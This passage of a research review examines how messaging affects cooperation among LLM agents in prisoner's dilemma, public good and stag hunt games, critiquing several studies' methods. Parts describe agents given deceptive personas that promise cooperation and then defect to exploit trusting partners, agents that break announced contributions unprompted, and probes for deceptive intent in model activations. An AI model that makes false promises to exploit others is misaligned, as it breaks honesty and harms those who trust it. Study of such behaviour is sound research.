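Some evidence from human players suggests that talking encourages forgiveness when actions are noisy. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a tenth of actions were also misreported. When players could see the same reports and talk before every round, an estimated 100% used lenient, forgiving strategies. But Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, found that messages about intentions raised cooperation in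 a noisy game only when cooperation was highly rewarding, and lowered it otherwise. The Gemma agents played with only one set of payoffs, so their results might also reverse with different payoffs.

### What a message reveals about the next move

Forgiveness is safer if a message helps to predict what its sender will do. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured how well messages predict moves using mutual information, which here is the amount by which an agent's message reduces uncertainty about its next move, given both players' last moves.

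The unit is the bit, which is the amount of uncertainty about a move that is equally likely to be cooperation or defection. If the message let a reader predict that move correctly 89% of the time, it would remove half of the uncertainty, or 0.5 bits. A message that removed 0.02 bits would raise the reader's accuracy only from 50% to about 58%.

Messages from benevolent and neutral agents provided 0.50 and 0.49 bits of information about the sender's move, and those from deceptive agents provided 0.02. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated, so a promise was almost no help in predicting their move. They defected 84% of the time after promising to cooperate, while neutral agents did so about 1% of the time and benevolent agents never did. Frequent defection can't explain the deceptive agents' low score, because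 although it left less uncertainty for messages to remove, a move with an 84% chance of being defection still has about 0.6 bits.

Mutual information measures how well a message predicts the sender's next move, not whether the message is honest. An agent that always wrote the opposite of its next move would be perfectly predictable. Mutual information also does not show that opponents acted on what they read. An honest message and a cooperative move may both reflect the sender's existing plan, and then the message would predict the move even if nobody received it.

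The timing of messages also makes them ambiguous. The prompt says that players may write before choosing their actions, but each agent actually writes after choosing, and its opponent reads the message in the next round. A truthful "I'm cooperating this round" therefore looks like a promise to cooperate in the next round, which the sender had not yet considered. This matters little if the sender keeps cooperating, but a sender that then defects may appear to have lied.

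Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for deceptive intent inside the model. Among the deceptive agents' promises, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity perfectly distinguished cases where the agent intended to defect from cases where it intended to cooperate but the experimenters reversed its action. A classifier trained on the agents' private reasoning did no better than chance. But the researchers recorded the activity just as the agent was stating its action, before it had written that round's message. The first classifier may have detected only which action the agent was about to name, so this result is weak evidence that the model represents an intention to deceive.

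### A public good and a lone deceiver

In the public good game, each of four agents chooses every round whether to harvest apples or clean up waste. The harvesters split the apples equally, and the cleaners get none. Eight units of waste arrive each round, and each cleaner removes four, so two cleaners are enough to keep waste from rising. Above 15 units of waste, the crop shrinks steadily, reaching zero at 100 units.

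Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one agent among three with a different persona. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Group | Lone agent, silent | Lone agent, open | Group total, silent | Group total, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 10.18 | 11.27 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 10.01 | 11.50 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | 1.86 | 0.79 | 9.78 | 10.75 |
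| One neutral, three deceptive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 8.38 | 11.25 |
| One benevolent, three neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 9.38 | 8.38 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 9.19 | 8.67 |

Messages nearly doubled the earnings of a deceptive agent grouped with three benevolent ones. The benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each, so the deceptive agent gained partly at their expense. Without messages, the deceptive persona gave no advantage, since a neutral agent in the same position earned slightly more. With messages, the neutral agent earned much less and the deceptive agent much more.

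Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, whereas benevolent and neutral agents almost never did so. The deceivers' companions cleaned in 62% to 63% of rounds without messages and 71% to 78% with them. Two cleaners per round keep waste from building up, and three companions can supply them by each cleaning two-thirds of the time. With messages, the companions cleaned more often than that, so the deceiver could harvest every round.

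More cleaning can also explain why messages reduced the total payoff in groups without a deceiver. If all four agents clean in the same round, nobody collects that round's apples. If each agent independently cleaned 75% of the time, this would happen in nearly a third of rounds. A deceiver that keeps harvesting prevents this waste, which helps explain why messages raised the total payoff in groups with a deceiver. Counting every act of cleaning as cooperation would hide both effects.

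Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to whether players can withhold the benefits of cooperation from a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can respond to cheating by defecting, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 5 to 1. In the public good game, an agent that stops cleaning leaves more waste for everyone. The other agents could see who had harvested, but they could not stop the deceiver from harvesting again.

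The trusting agents did have a weaker response: one of them could have harvested while the other two cleaned, which would have halved the deceiver's share without letting waste rise. Taking turns at harvesting would have protected the crop and some of their own income. They therefore suffered partly because they cleaned too much and partly because they could not exclude the deceiver. The two games also differ in the number of players and in whether everyone reads each message. A version of the public good game in which agents could bar someone from harvesting would test the explanation more directly.

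In a different public good game, from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, larger models without personas cooperated more when they could talk. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. The experimenters multiply the contributions by 1.6 and divide the result equally, so every extra token contributed raises the group's total. Averaged over six models, contributions rose from 5.9 tokens without messages to 14.5 with public messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents doubled their average contribution from 10 tokens to 20, which raised each agent's payoff from 26 to 32. Their cooperation rate was 100% in both conditions because they always contributed something.

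However, the results for individual models in that experiment are unreliable. The researchers ran the silent version twice, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agents contributed something 96% of the time in one run and 55.5% in the other. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 64% and 97%. Gemini's apparent gain from public messages could therefore be 44 percentage points or about 4.

Agents in public good games can also deceive without being given a deceptive persona. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents announced their contributions before choosing them and were not told to deceive. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but few by the last, while Llama 4 Maverick agents broke at least 83% throughout. Every game allowed announcements, so the results can't show whether announcements raised contributions. They do suggest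 that how often agents deceive can change with experience, which the Gemma agents' fixed personas leave out.

### Whether the rule changed

The higher rate at which agents return to cooperation after mutual defection is better evidence of a new rule than the strategy matches are, because it compares agents after the same event. But a mutual defection can come after many rounds of cooperation or be the tenth in a row. Suppose that an agent resumes cooperation with probability 0.30 after a single round of mutual defection and with probability 0.05 after a longer run. If 16% of mutual defections in games without messages were the first in a run, the average rate of return to cooperation would be 0.09. If 68% were the first in a run in games with messages, it would be 0.22. The same rule would then produce both of the rates that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report.

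These percentages are invented, but long runs of mutual defection did occur. In the silent game described earlier, both agents defected from round 20 to the end. Comparing only the first mutual defection in each game, among games with similar earlier play, would reduce this problem. Even if messages left the rule unchanged, they could still have prevented the long runs.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran into the same difficulty with a larger model. In their experiment, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, without chat, with chat before the first round only, or with chat before every round. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and 84% with a single opening chat. The researchers estimated what share of GPT-5.2's play fitted each of six strategies:

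| | No chat | Chat before first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 23% |

Anwar and Georgalos attribute this apparently large change of strategy to the different histories that GPT-5.2 faced. The model cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of games in every condition. The strategies can be told apart only in rounds after a defection, which made up 46.5% of rounds without chat but about 16% with it. The games with chat therefore provide much less evidence about whether chat changed the model's strategy.

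Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 was carrying out rules it had stated in the conversations, in which case they did affect its strategy. People and the model together stated a grim trigger rule in 10.4% of their contributions to the opening chats, but in only 0.9% when they could chat every round. GPT-5.2's estimated use of grim trigger follows the same pattern. Presenting the model with identical histories after different conversations would help separate the two explanations.

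One could run a similar test on the Gemma agents by replaying a round with substituted messages. The existing games may also contain useful evidence, because each agent privately wrote down its intended strategy before the first round, when it had no history and had read no messages. Any systematic difference between the plans in the open and silent games would therefore have to come from the prompt. Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not report this comparison.

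An experiment with bigger models shows that the prompt alone can have a large effect. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose each period whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs have the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. In 80 games per condition with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, an attack ended 65% of the games without communication and 42.5% of those with it.

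Chupilkin interprets this as evidence that signalling and reciprocity reduce conflict. But agents could not read each other's messages until the second period, and nearly all the attacks came in the first, in 51 silent games and 33 open ones. Only one game in each condition ended in a later attack. So the content of the messages can't explain the difference. Writing them probably didn't cause it either, because agents in both conditions filled in a message field, and they did so after listing their action.

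The agents may have treated the offer of a channel as a hint to cooperate, or held back because they expected to negotiate later. Either way, announcing the channel seems to have been enough to change their actions. Prompt wording could also have affected the Gemma agents, whose prompt in the silent condition added a sentence saying that they could not communicate.

### Steadier cooperation from round to round

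Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, tested whether messages make play steadier but did not try to identify particular strategies. Pairs of agents running on one of four small models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers presented the game in six contexts, including a neutral one, a business deal and a team project, and ran 100 games per model and context in each condition. In the open condition, agents exchanged one-sentence messages before choosing in each round, so both writing a message and reading one could affect that round's action.

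For each round, Lore and Heydari averaged the cooperation rate of all agents using the same model in the same context. They fitted a smooth curve through the ten averages. The score is the typical distance between the averages and the curve, so it is near 0 when cooperation changed smoothly and high when it jumped up and down.

Messages made the trajectory smoother in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 17 of those. In the neutral context, Qwen 2.5's score fell from 0.37 to 0.06. With 100 games, chance would typically move each round's average by no more than about 0.05, so a score of 0.37 suggests that agents in many separate games switched between cooperation and defection in the same rounds.

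Lore and Heydari also ran a version without random sampling, by setting the models' temperature to zero, and its results support this interpretation. Without messages, Granite 3.3 agents scored 0.52 in every context, about what they would have scored if they had all alternated between cooperation and defection in step. With messages, the score fell to 0 in five of the six contexts. Messages did not always have a stabilising effect, though. In the social context, Falcon 3 agents scored 0 without messages and 0.43 with them.

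The benefit mostly held when the prompts were reworded. Messages made play significantly steadier in 15 of the 24 comparisons with one reworded prompt and in 12 with another, although with the second prompt they also made play significantly less steady in one comparison. Messages limited to one word still made play significantly steadier in 13 comparisons, so at least two agents playing each other do not need lengthy negotiation for steadier play. In networks of 50 agents, one-word messages sometimes made cooperation less steady than it was without messages.

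A group that always defects scores 0, just like one that always cooperates, so a smoother average does not necessarily mean more cooperation. It also does not show that individual agents have settled on a strategy. If half the agents cooperated only in odd rounds and the other half only in even rounds, the average would stay at 50% while every agent switched in every round. Measuring each agent's switches avoids this problem, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%.

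## Replacing messages with placebo text, swapped text or numbers

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari found that agents switched actions much less often when they could exchange messages, but we can't tell from this comparison which part of messaging made the difference. The agents that could exchange messages both wrote and read them, their histories included earlier messages, and their prompts contained several extra paragraphs, including advice to evaluate messages critically. Any of these could have reduced the switching.

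Allowing messages can also have opposite effects for no visible reason. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma in three languages, with and without messages. Messages lowered the penalties of Llama 4 Maverick agents in Arabic and in most of the English games, but raised them in Vietnamese. For GPT-4o agents, messages generally raised penalties slightly in all three languages. The agents may have written different things in different languages, or reacted differently to similar messages, and comparing games with and without messages can't show which.

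Researchers can learn more by taking a recorded game, replacing the message an agent received just before it acts, and measuring how the probability of its next action changes when the rest of the history stays the same. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure of this kind for agents trained by trial and error. The paper distinguishes positive signaling, in which a message is related to what its sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what its receiver does. Some of the paper's agents showed only positive signaling, because their messages predicted their own next actions but had no effect on the other agent. The mutual information scores for the Gemma agents in the noisy prisoner's dilemma also measured only positive signaling.

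The result also depends on what replaces the message. Deleting a message removes both its content and the fact that a message arrived, whereas swapping in a message from another case removes only the relevant content. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) used both methods on question-answering models that pass each other internal states instead of text. On a set of maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 1 percentage point lower with the right message than with no message, but 6.17 points lower with a message about a different problem. The relevant content therefore raised accuracy by 5.17 points. A channel in a game could likewise both distract and inform agents, and comparing play with and without it would show only the net effect.

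### Seven versions of the same decision

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift or Harmony. In Snowdrift, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. The prompts presented each game in six contexts, such as business, diplomacy or a close friendship.

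For the replay, the researchers took 20 games with messages for each combination of model, game and context, for a total of 38,400 decisions. They presented each decision seven times, each time with different text just before the request for an action, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to the cooperative action, A, rather than B.

If an agent chooses A with probability *p* in one round and *q* in the next, the probability that its two actions differ is

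p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The term (q − p)² is the drift between rounds, and the rest is the agent's uncertainty within each round. An agent whose probability moves from 0.9 to 0.7 has a 34% chance of switching, with 4 percentage points from drift and 30 from uncertainty. If the probability moves from 0.95 to 0.05, the chance of switching is about 90%, nearly all of it from drift.

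The table shows how much each text reduced the expected switching rate, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean that the text increased the rate.

| Text shown before the action | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own text, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's text, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
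| Agent's own public message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Dummy text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dummy text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partner's real message made Qwen's play considerably steadier and Falcon's slightly steadier, but did nothing useful for Gemma or Granite.

However, the effect on Qwen was just as large when the researchers replaced the partner's message with the one Qwen itself had written that round, labelled as the partner's. The two agents' messages may have been nearly interchangeable, because the prompt limited them to one short sentence and barred them from disclosing their choice of action. Under those limits, the agents could express goodwill but not propose a plan such as "I'll play A until you play B".

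Qwen's switching rate depended more on who the prompt said had written a message than on who had actually written it. When the prompt presented the partner's exact words as something the agent had said earlier, the rate fell by only 4.4 points, about a third as much as when the prompt attributed the same words to the partner. The agent's own message, correctly labelled, had a similarly small effect.

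The dummy text was a list of facts beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green." When the prompt introduced it as unrelated text, it steadied Qwen more than half as much as a real message did. It steadied Falcon as much as a real message did, and Granite more. When the prompt attributed the same facts to the partner, all four models were less steady than with no message.

The two placebos give very different estimates of how much a message's content matters. A real message steadied Qwen by 21.1 points more than dummy text attributed to the partner, but by only 5.5 points more than dummy text labelled as unrelated. For Granite, the real message was 10.2 points better than one placebo and 3.2 points worse than the other. Dummy text attributed to the partner is closer in form to a real message, but it may not be neutral. A partner who answers a negotiation with facts about squares might seem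 erratic, which could make an agent less sure of what to do.

Qwen's result holds when compared with both placebos, so the content of a message did affect its next decision. Of the 12.9 points, 8.7 came from lower uncertainty within rounds and 4.2 from less drift between them. The unrelated text reduced uncertainty by nearly as much (6.4 points) but drift by only 1 point. Almost any text seems to have reduced Qwen's uncertainty, while a real message also helped keep its decisions the same between rounds. For Gemma and Granite, real messages reduced uncertainty but increased drift enough to cancel the benefit. These are all small models in two-player games, and only Qwen shows a clear effect of content over both placebos and silence.

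### What a replay leaves out

Messages had much larger effects over whole games than in the replay. Over whole games, they cut switching by 83.2 points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, compared with 12.9 and −0.8 for the latest message alone. The gaps were smaller for Gemma (14.5 versus −0.4) and Falcon (8.3 versus 4.4).

One reason is that the replayed decisions all come from games with messages. Deleting the latest message leaves the earlier ones, the instructions about messaging, and a history of play that may already have settled into a stable pattern, so the replay measures the effect of one additional message rather than of the whole channel.

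A replay also can't follow the consequences of a changed action. If a placebo had made an agent defect in round 3, its partner would have seen the defection, might have defected in round 4, and would probably have written something different. The replay of round 4 still uses the original history. Small effects on each decision can build up to large effects over a whole game. Suppose two agents each cooperate with probability 0.9 in every round until somebody defects. They would get through ten rounds without a defection 12% of the time, or 67% of the time if messages raised the probability to 0.98. A replay would show a difference of 8 points per decision, while the share of games with unbroken cooperation would rise by 55 points.

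The large whole-game effects may also reflect how these models play without messages more than any effect of negotiation. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched actions at every opportunity, even in Harmony, where A always gives the higher payoff. Most of the pairs that alternated perfectly switched together, from both choosing A to both choosing B and back. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would produce this pattern. They can't rule this out because they did not swap the action labels or change how the prompt presented earlier rounds. If this tendency is the cause, any text between one action and the next might stop the switching. Running whole games with dummy text in every round would test this.

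### Changing activations and replaying the whole game

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari ran one test in which later rounds could change, but they altered the models instead of the messages. A language model passes its prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. For Qwen and Falcon, which both have 28 layers, they compared the average activations after a message about mutual benefit with those after a message about self-interest. The difference defines a direction in the space of activations. They then had agents play new prisoner's dilemmas with messages, and removed the component along this direction from one layer's activations whenever an agent chose an action. They did not do this when agents wrote messages, though agents could still write different messages in response to different play.

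The test at each layer compared 60 altered games with 60 normal ones. Removing the component caused no significant increase in switching at any tested layer up to 18. At layer 20, switching rose by 9.9 percentage points for Qwen and 58.1 for Falcon. At layer 22, it rose from 6% to 70% for Qwen and by 52 points for Falcon.

The altered Qwen agents chose A in one round and B in the next, much as they did in games without messages. They were not choosing at random, since their average uncertainty was about that of an agent that is 97% sure of its action. This suggests that something in the later layers keeps the model's choices consistent from round to round when it has messages to read.

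It is less clear whether the effect comes from the meaning of the messages. A message about mutual benefit also favours action A, so the direction may partly represent which letter to answer with. The whole-game experiments also had no control that removed a random direction of the same kind, so other changes to the same layers might have disrupted play just as much.

### Steadier play and more cooperative play

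In these experiments, steadier agents mostly settled on cooperation rather than defection. With messages, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 58.6% to 82.1% of choices, and the share of rounds in which both agents defected fell from 25.1% to 8.2%. Average payoffs rose from 2.34 to 2.74 per round.

Much of this increase comes from agents that stopped alternating. An agent that alternates cooperates half the time, so its cooperation rate must change if it settles on one action. Qwen's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 43.7% to 90.5%. Where agents already cooperated without messages, messages could make them switch actions less often without making them noticeably more cooperative. Gemma's switching rate in the stag hunt fell from 16.7% to 11.5%, but its cooperation rate rose only from 90.9% to 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

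The replay scores measure only steadiness, so they don't show whether real messages made Qwen more cooperative than placebos did. In a further replay, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari set the partner's last action to A or B, then showed the agent a standard message in which the partner said it would pursue either the mutually beneficial outcome or its own highest score. Compared with the mutual-benefit message, the selfish message made Gemma's expected switching rate 11.9 points higher after the partner had chosen A, but 24.3 points lower after the partner had chosen B. Granite showed the same reversal. An agent that sees its partner defect and then reads a selfish message has little reason to hesitate, but it may well settle on defection.

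Over whole games, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and context, made no clear difference in 20, and made play less steady in five. Four of those five were games between friends (Falcon in Snowdrift and Harmony, Gemma in the stag hunt and Harmony), and the fifth was Gemma in the stag hunt between colleagues. Messages also made Falcon agents less steady in the social context of the earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment by Lore and Heydari. Nobody has tested why friendly settings would have this effect.

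### Words, numbers and noise

Using a placebo throughout the game can also capture the effects on later rounds. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, January 2026) did this with GPT-4o. A longer paper with the same title, by the same researchers (October 2026), added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 26,880 games.

Both used the same four types of game as Lorè, Zhu and Heydari. Each agent was prompted to be either cooperative or selfish, and both agents in a pair ran on the same model. Each pairing played 50 one-shot games and 20 ten-round games with each type of message. Agents either had no messages, wrote freely in English, or saw sequences of ten numbers from one of three sources. In one version, agents were asked to send the numbers as a message, but the numbers were given no meaning. In another, agents were asked for random numbers,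 with no mention of communication. In the third, a computer program generated the numbers. Each number version came in decimal and hexadecimal form, which makes eight versions including English and no messages.

Most of the GPT-4o results in the October paper do not come from a new run of the experiment. In three of the games, the most common numbers in the agents' messages and their exact frequencies are the same in both papers. The Snowdrift results differ, probably because the payoffs printed for that game in the January paper are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. The October paper corrects them.

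The table shows some of the largest differences in cooperation from the October results. Figures for repeated games are from the last round. "Any numbers" includes random numbers, and a mixed pair has one cooperative and one selfish agent.

| Model and game | Pair | Versions compared | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, repeated prisoner's dilemma | Mixed | Words / any numbers | 53% / 19% |
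| Mistral Large, repeated Harmony | Selfish | Words / all other versions | 30% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one-shot prisoner's dilemma | Selfish | Words / decimal messages | 2% / 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one-shot stag hunt | Selfish | Words / decimal messages | 4% / 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3, one-shot prisoner's dilemma | Selfish | Words / all other versions | 33% / 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3, repeated prisoner's dilemma | Selfish | Words / any numbers | 18% / 96% |
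| Claude Haiku 4.5, repeated Snowdrift | Mixed | Program's random numbers / words and decimal messages | 33% / 8% |
| Mistral Large, one-shot prisoner's dilemma | Cooperative | Program's random numbers / all other versions | 59% / 95% |

In the repeated dilemma, GPT-4o agents cooperated more when they exchanged words than when they exchanged numbers. In the one-shot dilemma, words also raised cooperation between selfish GPT-4o agents from 0% to 14%, while numbers did not raise it. But selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated much less with words than with numbers. In the one-shot stag hunt, mixed pairs of GPT-4o agents cooperated 52% of the time without messages and 35% with either words or decimal messages. Random numbers made no difference there, so the drop for GPT-4o depended on something about the agents' own messages.

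DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated as much when messages were noise as when they had content. In the repeated dilemma, selfish pairs cooperated in at least 88% of final choices with every kind of number, including the program's random numbers. Words probably disrupted an existing tendency to cooperate that numbers left intact. In repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated more with any kind of message than without messages, and the program's random numbers tended to help most. With Mistral Large, however, random numbers reduced cooperation even between two cooperative agents.

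These comparisons change more than the content of the messages. Agents writing in English were told to stay in character, treat the scenario as real and be convincing. Agents sending numbers as messages were also told to stay in character, but those writing random numbers were not. A selfish agent that has just written a persuasive selfish message may defect because it wrote that message rather than because of the messages it read. The repeated dilemma was also unusual because agents knew that there would be ten rounds and that only the penalty from the last one would count. This makes it closer to a one-shot game with nine practice rounds. Buscemi and colleagues chose these comparisons to support the patterns they highlight, so the differences are larger than is typical.

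Numerical messages seem to do little to increase cooperation among human players. *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2005) found that chat-room discussion substantially raised contributions to a public good, but that messages limited to numbers had no net effect. Results for the language models are less consistent. Depending on the model, cooperation can be much higher with numbers than with words, lower, or about the same.

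### Whether agents read the numbers

In one-shot Harmony, 65% of the decimal numbers that GPT-4o agents sent were 5, the payoff from mutual cooperation. This doesn't show that receivers used the numbers.

Buscemi and colleagues tested for listening by checking whether an agent's action was statistically related to the most frequent number in the message it received. In one-shot games, the relationship was significant in 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game, pairing and number format when agents sent numbers as messages, in 23 of 57 when agents wrote random numbers, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from a program. They conclude that receivers are sensitive to numbers that agents generate, whether or not the sender means to communicate.

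Differences between the two agents' roles could also explain this result, because the test pools both agents' decisions and its shuffled comparison, as described, mixes the roles. Suppose that a cooperative agent always sends 3s and cooperates, while its selfish partner always sends 5s and defects. Every agent that receives 5s then cooperates and every agent that receives 3s defects, even if neither reads the messages. The program's numbers don't depend on who receives them, so they would show no such relationship. Testing each role separately would remove this problem. Giving an agent the numbers from a different game, as Zhang and Emu did with messages about other questions, would test directly whether it responds to the numbers it receives.

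Some individual exchanges show that agents read the numbers. In one prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative GPT-4o agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, and its selfish partner replied with the same sequence plus its next two terms, then defected. But the numbers did not work as a code for actions. In 18 of the 50 mixed stag hunts with decimal messages, the cooperative agent sent only 4s and the selfish one only 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of these games and defected in the other nine.

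## Changing who can read whose messages

Researchers can also change the channel's topology, which is the pattern of who can read whose messages, without changing the messages themselves. If messages help agents cooperate by revealing what the others plan to do, hiding some of them should make cooperation less likely. In the main experiment of this kind, hiding messages nearly ended cooperation when the prompt mentioned it, but had little effect when it didn't. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

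### One word in a four-player stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a stag hunt. Each agent earns 10 points if all four hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters earn nothing and each hare hunter earns 3. To maximize its expected score, an agent should hunt stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will. If it thinks the others are equally likely to hunt stag and choose independently, it needs to be about 67% sure of each one, because 0.67³ is about 0.3.

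The four agents ran on Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In the open condition, each agent broadcast a single word before choosing, and everyone saw all four words. Cooperation was 0% in the silent condition and 96.7% in the open one. In another version, with pairs of agents from the same model family, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou found vaguer words such as "together" less effective, perhaps because they don't name an action. But agents that already meant to hunt stag may have been more likely to write it.

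The abstract of the conference version, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), gives 48.3% instead of 96.7%. The lower figure is exactly half the higher one before rounding (29/60 and 29/30). This may be because an earlier calculation counted each agent's word and action as two decisions, although only the action could count as cooperation.

The prompts may have contributed to the increase. The silent condition's prompt asked agents to analyse "the risk of coordination failure". The open condition's prompts left this out and told agents to send a word that would help them coordinate with the others. But these prompts also asked agents to consider whether the words they read were a trick.

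Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public good game with four agents. The 20-token endowment and multiplier of 1.6 were the same as in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, but agents could pay to punish each other after contributing. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs. Since each extra token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, the agents must have lost more to punishment when they could talk.

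In a version with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, the multiplier was 4. When agents could send messages, cooperation rose from 0% to 100% and the average payoff from 192.1 to 480.0. But in a group of four, a multiplier of 4 returns exactly one token to an agent for each token it contributes, so the agent loses nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma. The paper's remaining games, including two-player and four-player prisoner's dilemmas, supplied lessons for agents to read before the public good game. The full sequence of lessons lowered payoffs by 27.4%.

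### Broadcast, ring and star

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used the same stag hunt to test what happens when agents can't read every message. They ran 20 games of five rounds in each condition, with the same four models in their main group. The table shows whose messages each agent could read; agent A is the hub of the star.

| Reader | Broadcast | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
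| **A** | B, C, D | B, D | B, C, D |
| **B** | A, C, D | A, C | A |
| **C** | A, B, D | B, D | A |
| **D** | A, B, C | A, C | A |

In the disclosed version, the experimenters used the prompt to tell each agent whose messages it could see and, in the ring and star, that other messages were hidden. In the undisclosed version, they removed the same messages without telling the agents. El Mir and colleagues call this version "silent", although the agents still exchanged messages.

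| | Broadcast | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which all four hunted stag, disclosed | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Rounds in which all four hunted stag, undisclosed | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Individual choices to hunt stag, disclosed | 82% | 35% | 24% |
| Individual choices to hunt stag, undisclosed | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Average payoff per round, disclosed | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average payoff per round, undisclosed | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

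The agents in the disclosed ring and star earned less than the 3 points each could have earned by always hunting hare. Some kept hunting stag even though the group almost never succeeded.

Mixtral and DeepSeek account for most of the collapse in the disclosed ring. Mixtral chose stag only 7% of the time and DeepSeek 8%, while Llama still chose it 67% of the time and Qwen 59%. Every group contained one agent of each model, so either Mixtral or DeepSeek could make the whole group fail by not choosing stag. The drop would have been smaller in a game that rewarded partial cooperation.

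Cooperation in the undisclosed ring stayed between 96% and 100% when El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. One repeat replaced Llama and DeepSeek with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another replaced only Llama with GPT-4o.

In a separate test with broadcast messages, El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that always wrote "stag" and then hunted hare, so the group could never succeed. The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second.

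### What else the prompts changed

In their abstract, El Mir and colleagues say their results establish that coordination fails because agents reason about hidden information, not because information is lost. In the body of the paper, they call this explanation a conjecture. The two versions of the experiment differ in several ways besides disclosure. A third broadcast condition, which served as the baseline for the test with the deceptive program, helps separate the effects of some of these differences.

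| | Baseline | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that there are four players | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says whose messages are visible | No | Yes | No |
| Asks what unseen players might have said and whether it is safe to cooperate | No | Yes | No |
| Removes unseen players from the game history | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| All-player cooperation with broadcast messages | 77% | 70% | 100% |

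All three broadcast conditions let every agent read every word, so neither lost information nor awareness of hidden messages can explain the 30-point difference between 70% and 100% cooperation. Most of the difference seems to come from whether the prompt states the number of players. The baseline and undisclosed broadcast prompts differ only in this respect, and their cooperation rates differed by 23 points. The other 7 points correspond to the notice about visibility and the question about safety, and could easily be chance, since the 95% margins of error are 13 points for the baseline and 15 for the disclosed version.

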